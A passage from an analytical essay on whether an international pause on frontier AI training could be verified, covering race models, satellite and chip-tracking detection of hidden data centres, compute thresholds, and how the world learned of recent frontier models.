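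Iraq is a more disputed case. Coe and Vaynman say that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors because he believed the United States would use them to help overthrow him. They reject the common view that he wanted to keep Iran unsure whether he had weapons, citing research that found no evidence for it. Baliga and Sjöström treat Iraq as an example of deterrence by doubt, and cite a report that he refused to remove all doubt about his weapons because he thought removing it would encourage his enemies to attack. He would have behaved the same way under either motive, and refusing inspectors would not have shown that Iraq had weapons.

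In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask which technologies make this problem worst. They examine 24 that states have used to arm themselves and rate each on two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely the technology is spread through the armed forces and the economy, which determines how many unrelated secrets an inspector might see.

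| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | Long-range missiles: the best prospects for agreement | Nuclear technology: states need intrusive inspections but can accept them |
| **High integration** | Warships and aircraft: states rely on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections | Cyber weapons and modern space systems: almost no agreements |

Nuclear material is hard to monitor because a civilian plant can produce fuel for a bomb. But nuclear sites are fairly isolated from the rest of the economy, so inspectors learn little there about anything else. Vaynman and Volpe put AI in a "dead zone", where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is highly integrated into the economy. They expect arms control to fail for military AI and suggest that states regulate behaviour instead. They concede that governments could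 then respond only after the damage was done.

Their verdict may be too pessimistic for a pause. They have in mind inspectors who must read an AI system's code to learn whether it is military. A compute threshold applies to any large training run, whatever its purpose, so inspectors would need to know only how much computation took place. Daley accepts that monitoring large clusters is promising, but warns that even records of chip use could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Better analysis would help monitors find forbidden runs but also infer such secrets, so states might hand over less data.

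### When it is dangerous to know how close a rival is

A separate group of models deals with AI races in which nobody has agreed to stop. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of disaster.

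They found that more information makes disaster more likely. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut safety, while one that knows nothing can't tell whether the extra risk would change the result. The figures below follow from their formulas for two teams. Enmity is how much a team minds losing, and at its maximum the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capability ranges from 0 to the number shown, and the wider the range, the less cutting safety affects who wins.

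| Case | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum enmity, capability range 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half that enmity, capability range 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor the rival's. If teams already know their own, learning the rival's as well raises the risk in the first row and lowers it in the second.

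The model assumes that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, through what they call decisiveness:

chance that state 1 wins = e^(m·k₁) ÷ (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

Here k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores, e is the constant 2.718, and m is decisiveness. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 77 percent if m is 6, and 98 percent if m is 20. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high, above about 6 in the paper's main example. Below that, the benefit of learning that a rival's score is far from one's own outweighs the danger of learning that it is close.

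They illustrate this with several historical races. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed Americans that a rival they had underestimated was slightly ahead, and the United States sped up its own satellite programme. In the missile race, the United States built up its arsenal because it overestimated the Soviet one. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. By 1961 the United States had built 40 intercontinental missiles and discovered that the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

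Emery-Xu and colleagues' use of South Africa is less convincing. They say that by not testing, it avoided a race with rivals who might have reacted to its progress. But South Africa had no close competitor for the bomb, and the superpowers were so far ahead that a test would hardly have made them race. Pakistan's decision to answer India's 1998 tests with its own would have been a better example of what secrecy can prevent.

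Work on states and people that fall behind has produced broadly similar results. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind waits until it catches up to use a risky technology, provided the rivalry is only moderate or the state is not very capable. A capable state that is behind in a bitter rivalry may take the risk sooner. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices paid more immediately and brought faster progress, but raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. Players who fell behind took more risks.

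The race models do not show that a pause would work better without monitoring, because they concern knowledge of how capable a rival is, whereas a pause depends on knowing whether the rival is complying. Uncertainty about the technology itself, however, may favour a pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leading and a trailing state deciding whether to accept a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If both are sure that someone can build it, and neither fears catastrophe enough, the leader grows confident and the laggard desperate, and they race. A pause is rational in more cases if the states have moderate doubts about whether anyone can win, or if the prize for winning is smaller.

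In practice, it is hard to check that a laboratory has stopped without also learning how far it had got. If the pause then collapsed, each state would know how close its rival was, which is dangerous when winning the race would be decisive. Reporting only whether a training run had crossed the threshold would reduce that danger and reveal fewer of the secrets that make states refuse inspections.

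## Technical studies of finding hidden AI training

No one can report that a secret training run has crossed a threshold without first knowing that the run exists. Research on detecting such runs covers three separate questions: where the AI chips are, what they are computing, and how capable the resulting model is. A nuclear test nearly settled the question of capability for a weapon, because it showed that the device worked and roughly how powerful it was. Most of what a government can learn today about an uncooperative rival's AI concerns only where the chips are.

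### Counting and locating the chips

*How to Catch a GPU*, a July 2026 paper by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, brings together the main public statistics. (GPUs are the type of chip most often used to train AI.) It uses data from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, which put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them, or 78 percent, to the company that owned them, but had identified the sites that house about 3 million, or 15 percent, because sales records often show who bought a chip but not which building it went to.

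Of the other 4.5 million chips, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is loose because the missing chips probably have many owners in many countries.

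Epoch AI looked only for sites large and visible enough to confirm from public sources, so the 15 percent is not a detection rate. An intelligence agency could presumably find more.

American export controls are a real test of how well a government can track chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an inference about undetected smuggling. China never agreed to these controls, so an agreement it had joined should work better. Still, smugglers moved chips in bulk against the wishes of the country whose companies designed them, and the high estimate is more than five times the low one.

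The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, is more optimistic. In July 2026 it published Plan A, an imagined agreement between the United States and China to monitor each other's AI development. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the project estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, using manufacturers' customer records and the size of most data centres. This is higher than Epoch AI's 78 percent because the project assumes that both governments open company records and admit auditors.

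The project also estimated how much computing power China could hold back. According to the result quoted in a reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, an effort that began a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". Ambiguous evidence might come much sooner. The US could then be suspicious enough to consider resuming its own development, but lack evidence that would persuade other governments to impose sanctions.

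Even 1.4 percent of today's stock would be about 280,000 chips. Supporters of Plan A reply that a secret project of that size could not keep pace with the open ones, as Rodriguez and Cox put it in a summary of the plan. That is plausible under Plan A, because monitored development would continue with nearly all of the world's chips. Under a pause, the open projects would stop, so even a slow secret project could gain on them.

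### The evidence for a 10-megawatt limit

Satellites can find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents give off about 10 megawatts of heat and fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. A site like that usually has cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do, so a small building with a row of them stands out. At lower power, the equipment looks much like that of other commercial buildings.

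They conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. The evidence is a single piece of open research, Joshua Clymer's program for classifying satellite images. It recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts.

This sample is too small to show where detection starts to fail. It apparently contained no site between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the limit could lie anywhere in that range. Four misses are also little evidence of how often the program would miss a small site. A program that spots half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about once in 16 tries. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the study shows detection is possible at 10 megawatts, but doesn't show the smallest size a more determined search could find.

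The figure also leaves out false alarms, which matter at least as much as misses in the models of punishment. Suppose a country has 100,000 industrial buildings and five of them are secret data centres. A program that found all five but wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others would produce a list of about 1,000 buildings, only five of them secret data centres. Analysts would need other evidence, such as electricity records or an informant, to shorten the list.

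Recognising a data centre in a photograph is easier than knowing where to look for one. Epoch AI usually starts from news reports, permits and existing databases. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes its warning that it may overlook many sites below 100 megawatts, ten times the size at which Clymer's program began to succeed. Mostly, nobody is trying to hide these sites. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state actively conceals a site, nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be difficult to hide. They describe their estimates of what concealment could achieve as very uncertain.

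A government that found an undeclared 10-megawatt site would still have to show that the site was being used for something forbidden. An earlier study estimated that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide in 2023. The true number was probably higher, because the count left out many company-owned and Chinese sites.

### How long a hidden site would need

Whether a site of 10,000 chips matters depends on how quickly it could break the rules. A draft agreement discussed in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) credits 16 H100s with 15,840 trillion operations per second, or 9.9 × 10^14 each. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) If the chips achieve 40 percent of that peak, then:

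10,000 chips × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^18 operations per second

Dividing a compute threshold by this speed gives the time needed to reach it. The table also gives this time for sites ten times smaller and ten times larger.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
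| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits on training compute in four proposed agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's draft, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* sets the limit at 10^25. *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* set it at 10^27. Epoch AI projected that developers would have trained about ten notable models with more than 10^26 operations by 2026, and over 200 by 2030.

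Satellites are well suited to checking a ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP. A site of 10,000 chips would need eight years to reach that limit, so a state that wanted to break it sooner would need a much larger site. A ban at 10^24 FLOP is far harder to check from outside, because a site a tenth of the size that satellites reliably find could break it in a month. Lower limits are safer because they forbid more training, but outsiders are less able to verify them on their own.

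MIRI's draft deals with this by requiring states to register any cluster of more than 16 H100s. A cluster of exactly 16 would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which leaves a wide margin. But satellites cannot find 16 chips, so the rule depends on tracking the chips.

Two of the proposals also limit the speed of a cluster. Speed is easier to check than total operations because an inspector can count the chips once without learning how long they ran. *A Narrow Path* would ban clusters faster than 10^19 operations per second. That is the peak speed of about 10,000 H100s, almost exactly the size at which satellite detection becomes reliable. Aguirre's limit is ten times higher.

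Short runs also leave little time to catch them. If an agency has a 20 percent chance each year of discovering a secret project, as assumed earlier, it would have a 16 percent chance of catching a run that lasted 290 days, but less than a 0.2 percent chance of catching one that lasted three days. Almost any warning of the three-day run would have to come while the state was collecting the chips or building the site.

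### What a government can check without permission

Satellites and spies can watch a state without its consent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much access they need from the suspected state. Three longer studies also estimate how much work remains before each method is ready. The table combines their findings.

| Method | What it can show | Does the inspected state have to agree? | When it could be ready |
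|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Where large sites are | No | Now |
| Spying and interception | Potentially anything, but unreliably | No | Now |
| Whistleblower programmes | Potentially anything, if somebody talks | Partly, to protect those who report | Soon |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in what a state has declared | Yes | Soon |
| Inspectors who count chips | Where declared chips are | Yes | At once |
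| Devices attached to chips or networks | What the chips are computing | Yes | From several months to about two years |
| New security features inside chips | Where chips are and what they are computing | Yes | Several years |

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between them, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think that each layer, if fully developed, could verify an agreement by itself, and that several together would compensate for one another's weaknesses. They suggest that only national intelligence may be feasible without the other side's cooperation. They class satellite images as a less robust supplement.

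The most ambitious of these methods are meant to show what known chips have been used for without revealing a company's secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains how this could work. While a data centre operates, monitoring hardware produces "commitments", short strings of characters computed from the code and data in use. A commitment doesn't reveal the data, but it lets anyone check later that the data is the same. The operator then takes the real code and data to a neutral data centre that both governments have helped to build and secure. Computers there check them against the commitments, test whether the work followed the rules, and report only the result.

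*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes a related method called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of every job its chips have run, and inspectors rerun some of the jobs to check the register. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip time would not have been enough for a forbidden run.

A lower threshold requires a more complete register. If inspectors check a site of 10,000 chips every 90 days, a run of 10^25 operations would take about a third of the chips' time between checks, so the operator must account for at least two-thirds of that time. A run of 10^24 would take only 3 percent, so the operator must account for 97 percent. Ordinary breakdowns and idle time could make that difficult even for an honest operator, so a low threshold would produce more false alarms.

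The studies differ on how soon any of this could work. Harack and colleagues say engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one such device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, but that most other methods need years of research. Astral Codex Ten gives one to two years for the monitoring hardware in Plan A. Baker and colleagues give no date, but warn that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

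The shortest estimate is for simple hardware, not a complete system that rival governments trust. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. All these estimates are the opinions of researchers who work on verification, since nobody has built such a system at full scale.

A pause agreed before then could use a cruder method. Inspectors could visit declared data centres at once, count the chips and install cameras. If a chip's activity remained in doubt, Koopmanschap and Barten say, the operator could switch it off and inspectors could check that it stayed off. Checking that a chip is off is much easier than proving what it has been calculating. But a total shutdown would stop the chips from serving customers, which makes governments less likely to accept it.

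Researchers disagree most about how far to rely on evidence from people. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers and interviews as full layers of verification. Harack and colleagues doubt that such evidence is reliable enough to support an agreement on its own, and MIRI's draft gives interviews only a supplementary role. But MIRI notes that a data centre needs technicians, suppliers and researchers, any of whom might talk. It also expects whistleblowers to come forward, because states would probably sign such an agreement only if fear of AI were already widespread. The Soviet germ-weapons programme offers mixed support for this expectation, since a defector exposed its scale, but only after 14 years.

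A state that is cheating can refuse to admit inspectors or attach the devices. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation, and that governments could presume the state was hiding something worse, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. This would give governments something much closer to a nuclear test, because everyone would know which state had turned inspectors away and when. The presumption could still be wrong, as it was about Iraq in 2003.

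### Judging the finished model

Of the methods that work without consent, only spying reveals much about how capable a secret model is. The number of chips and the length of a training run set an upper limit on the computation used to train it, but they do not show the quality of the data or training methods.

The usual way to learn what a model can do is to test it. According to Scher and Thiergart, foreign inspectors would have to be sure they had been given the real model, protect both sides' secrets during the test, and use tests that measure the right things. Secure hardware can help with the first two. The third is hard even for a company testing its own model, because the science of evaluation is at an early stage.

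A government with no access is in a much worse position. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a commission of the US Congress, gave the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model that outsiders could not try. If China wanted to know what it could do, Lohn said, "they have to steal it". The America First Policy Institute, an American think tank, says that companies use their best models internally for months before anyone outside hears of them. The developers in both examples were working legally, and a state that had trained a model in breach of a pause would have more reason to keep it away from outsiders.

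### Data centres as enrichment plants

One reply to the sceptics is that a data centre is more like an enrichment plant than a nuclear test, because a state must build it before it can train a prohibited model. Foreign governments found Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta nearly 20 years before the country tested a bomb.

This is a good argument about large new data centres. Epoch AI explains that their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations are visible from above, and that even low-resolution satellite images show when builders clear the land and put up the walls. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the gigawatt-scale sites on Epoch AI's map take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Rival governments would therefore have at least a year to ask what such a site was for.

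The warning is less useful if the state already has the chips. Both the United States and China have large data centres that do lawful work, and either could use one for a forbidden run without changing anything outside the building. A state with 100,000 H100-equivalents could pass 10^26 operations in a month. It would be in a similar position to a country with a big civilian enrichment industry, which could quickly make bomb material. With uranium, though, inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched it. As Epoch AI concedes in the 404 Media report, even a perfect analysis of a data centre may leave outsiders "in the dark about who uses it".

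Enrichment work has also escaped notice, as Iraq's did in the 1980s. The comparison supports the view that outsiders can often, but not always, detect preparations.

Computation differs most from uranium in how the amount needed changes over time. A first bomb takes much the same amount of uranium every year, but the computation needed for a given AI capability keeps falling as researchers find better methods. If it halves each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today, or 290 days on 10,000 chips, would take only 36 days on the same chips in three years. A cheat willing to wait 290 days would then need only 1,250 chips, far too few for satellites to find reliably.

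Koopmanschap and Barten conclude from this that the search for hidden sites will fail before other parts of an agreement do. They divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing the use of monitored chips to break the rules, keeping new chips from going missing, and finding chips already hidden. Inspectors can watch a chip in a monitored building however low the threshold is, although watching more sites costs more. Finding hidden chips becomes harder as the sites that matter become smaller.

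This is why Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Tracking is easier because few companies can produce the parts. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and only one makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. If inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, at the start of the agreement. An error in that first count would be hard to correct later.

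### Training across many sites, and under water

The estimates so far assume that a large run needs one large site. Engineers have usually trained frontier models at one site because the chips must constantly exchange results over very fast connections. In distributed training, groups of chips in different places work on the same model and exchange less data. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres too. Harack and colleagues start from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that distributed training will lose almost no efficiency.

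Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, imagined a future in which models train on thousands of scattered computers "below the waterline of the monitoring systems". He was commenting on an experiment with a model of one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), compared with 405 billion for Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024. The experiment showed that the method works at a small scale, but not that it can produce a frontier model.

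MIRI changed its draft agreement to address this possibility. The original version already banned distributed training above the limit, but groups of chips too small to require registration could still have worked together. After simulating such networks, MIRI added a rule that states must also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. According to MIRI, this nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and requires five times as many locations. A cheater would need tens of thousands of locations, each with technicians who might report it, and MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such a network could stay secret.

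That conclusion seems reasonable while distributed training remains so cumbersome, but it depends on two untested assumptions: that the simulation's extrapolation from published experiments holds for much larger runs, and that governments have already located nearly all existing chips. Distributed training would also weaken any evidence inspectors found, because a handful of unregistered chips might be part of a forbidden run or might belong to a careless company. A government could not justify sanctions against a major power on that basis.

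Underwater data centres look like a smaller problem. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) asked whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. The idea has some precedent. Microsoft ran 864 servers in a sealed capsule off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and they failed at about an eighth of the rate of similar servers on land. The Chinese company Highlander operates underwater data centres commercially.

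Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be much harder. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop every half hour. Many faults in such clusters need a technician to clean or reconnect a cable, which is extremely difficult inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. Teague and colleagues think a rich state could overcome this with enough spare equipment, but only at great cost and with long delays.

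Foreign governments would have the best chance of noticing an underwater site while the state was building or servicing it. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables such a site would need. The site would be much harder to find once it was running. Teague and colleagues consider secret sites on land the more likely danger.

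### Improvements without a new training run

A threshold on large training runs also misses improvements to a model that already exists. A developer can train a finished model further on a particular skill (post-training) or let it use more computation to answer each question. Scher and Thiergart focus on large initial runs but say future agreements may also have to cover post-training and everyday use. They say monitoring every copy of a model in use is difficult, and suggest keeping the model inside a few closely watched data centres.

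MIRI's draft would limit post-training to 10^23 operations. 100 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed could reach that limit in 29 days. Satellites could not identify such a small site, and its electricity use would be ordinary for a medium-sized business. Other governments would probably learn of an undeclared site only through chip records, an intelligence source or someone who worked there.

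## How the world has learned of frontier AI models so far

Foreign governments have rarely had to search for frontier AI models, because the owners have usually announced them. These announcements are the closest AI has come to a public test. The owner chose when to make each one, and usually how much outsiders could check.

### A surprise that was already public

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) rated it comparable to o1, an American model from OpenAI. According to CTV News, investors around the world sold technology shares because they feared cheap Chinese models could threaten companies such as Nvidia.

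Much of what alarmed them had been public for almost a month. In late December DeepSeek had released V3, the model from which it built R1, along with the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The report said that DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, using 2.788 million chip-hours. It estimated the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

The December report was public, but it did not become common knowledge until share prices fell. R1 was also new in that anyone could download its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and see how well it reasoned. The chips were probably awkward for American officials. The US government had barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to China in October 2022, and the H800 was a weaker version that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers.

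DeepSeek first disclosed the cost of training R1 in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. The training that turned V3 into R1 cost $294,000, and DeepSeek used 512 H800 chips for 80 hours. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* notes that this excludes the cost of V3, which estimates put at tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. DeepSeek's own figure for V3 leaves out earlier research and experiments, so that figure and a much higher estimate for the whole project could both be right.

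DeepSeek's chips also remained in dispute. In June 2025 American officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of H100s since the export ban, while Nvidia said DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In September DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time that it also owned A100s, another type covered by the ban, and had used them in early experiments.

OpenAI's researchers reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed the R1 paper, told Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that he couldn't be 100 percent sure DeepSeek hadn't copied them, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method showed that it probably worked without such copying. In September 2026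 the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, and two other agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

R1's release showed what the model could do but not how DeepSeek had made it. The parties to an agreement with a compute threshold would need to know how a model was made.

### What outsiders can learn from a released model

An outsider can use a model's size to estimate how much computation its training took. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) did this for DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion parameters. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter, which gives 13.4 trillion tokens, close to the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek reported. The resulting estimate was 2.9 × 10^24 operations, or about 2.5 million chip-hours, a little below the reported 2.8 million. By that estimate, V3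 would have broken the limit of 10^24 in MIRI's draft agreement, but none of the higher limits in the other three proposals.

This estimate works only if the developer followed the rule of thumb. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on five times as much text, the run would have taken about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which would also have exceeded the 10^25 limit. The published weights would have been the same size. The weights also don't show where the chips were, or whether 2,048 of them ran for 57 days or 20,000 ran for six.

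The step from V3 to R1 was much smaller. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower connections between chips. At 40 percent of peak speed, 512 H800s would perform about 6 × 10^22 operations in 80 hours. If the whole $294,000 was spent renting chips at $2 per chip per hour, the total would be about 2 × 10^23. MIRI's limit for further training of a finished model, 10^23, lies between these two estimates. The training that turned V3 into R1, the model that shook the markets, was therefore close to the smallest amount that even the strictest draft would forbid. The 512 chips would also draw only about half a megawatt, too little for satellites to detect reliably.

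Outsiders can measure a released model's abilities much better than they can trace its history. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second overall on 17 November 2026, within days of its release, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It also compares models whose weights are public. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and the model led that group by 3 December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). These public rankings describe a model's abilities in far more detail than seismograph readings describe a bomb.

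Tests of a published model cover only the version that the developer released. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi's training, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. A government that tested the published model would learn little about any stronger version that Moonshot had kept.

A test can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in April 2026 but let Britain's AI Security Institute test it. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, tested about a month after the launch, succeeded in three of ten attempts at a simulated cyberattack that no model had finished before.

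If a state that had joined a pause released a model much better than its last one, other governments would have good reason to be suspicious. But the state could reply that it had finished the large training run before the pause began, or credit better post-training, more computation for each answer or distillation from someone else's model. If the model could describe events since the pause began without looking them up, the state must have trained it after that date, but a small, permitted update could have added that information.

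### Results from models that nobody else could use

In May 2026 OpenAI announced a mathematical result from a model that it had not released. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The model disproved mathematicians' long-held belief that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. It found an infinite family of arrangements that have more such pairs than the grids do, by a factor that grows as a power of the number of points.

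Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. OpenAI had given several of them early access to the proof and published their reactions, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026). They could confirm that the proof was correct without being able to use the model that had found it.

Anthropic's four papers on lattice cryptography, published on 30 November 2026, also came from an internal model. New encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers are based on this type of cryptography. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one paper describes a new quantum attack on two of the standards, while the other three support the security of lattice systems. The proofs are machine-checked. The attack is far from practical, since breaking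 even the weakest versions of the standards would take more than 2^1000 operations.

Anthropic had shown the results to a group of cryptographers two weeks earlier. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the group asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. Outsiders would need similar information to judge the model. A published success shows that the model can solve at least one hard problem, but not how many others it failed to solve or how much computing time and human help it needed.

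A correct proof does not show that an AI found it. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted their models credited, but a government hiding a model could publish the same proof under a mathematician's name.

### Weaknesses that officials would not name

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers, the NSA and two other American agencies said in a joint statement that AI companies had told them of other discoveries, which affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies added that these were not an "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. It did not say which systems were affected or exactly what the companies had found (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

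The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms in current use, and was separate from Anthropic's published research. He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reported that the prime minister's office agreed with the NSA's assessment.

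Until then, the public could only infer that someone had a model able to make such discoveries. Anthropic (2026) confirmed this on 5 December in a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the US government. They withheld their methods and the exact dates. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) noted a day later that the affected standards were still unnamed.

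Foreign governments thus learned at different times and in different detail. Britain had a classified briefing, while a government without one, such as China's, presumably had to rely on the public statements unless its spies knew more. It would learn from them that two American companies had models able to find flaws in widely used cryptography. It would not learn how serious the flaws were or how strong the models might be, so a cautious government would plan for something worse than the Americans had described.

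Investors reacted in much the same way. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. An American official assured people that "bank accounts are not being drained."

### How late the news came

| What became public | An earlier step | When the public learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
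| The cost of R1's training and the chips used | DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 | 17 September 2025 | Eight months |
| The unit distance result | OpenAI gave its model the problem | May 2026 | About two weeks |
| The lattice papers | Anthropic showed them to cryptographers on 16 November 2026 | 30 November 2026 | Two weeks |
| The unnamed cryptographic weaknesses | Anthropic and OpenAI found them "in recent months" | 2 December 2026 | Not disclosed |

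The figure for the unit distance result comes from Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. These delays all start after training ended, which is the date that matters most for a pause, so the gap between training and disclosure must be longer in each case. OpenAI, for example, could not give its model the problem until the model existed. Internal use of the kind the America First Policy Institute describes can add months to the gap.

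### A state with reason to stay silent

Companies publicise strong models because customers and investors reward them for it. A holdout's companies would have the same motive, so the public record is a fair guide to what they can do, though it may be months out of date. It is a much weaker guide to what a secret defector can do, because a defector would admit a breach by announcing its model.

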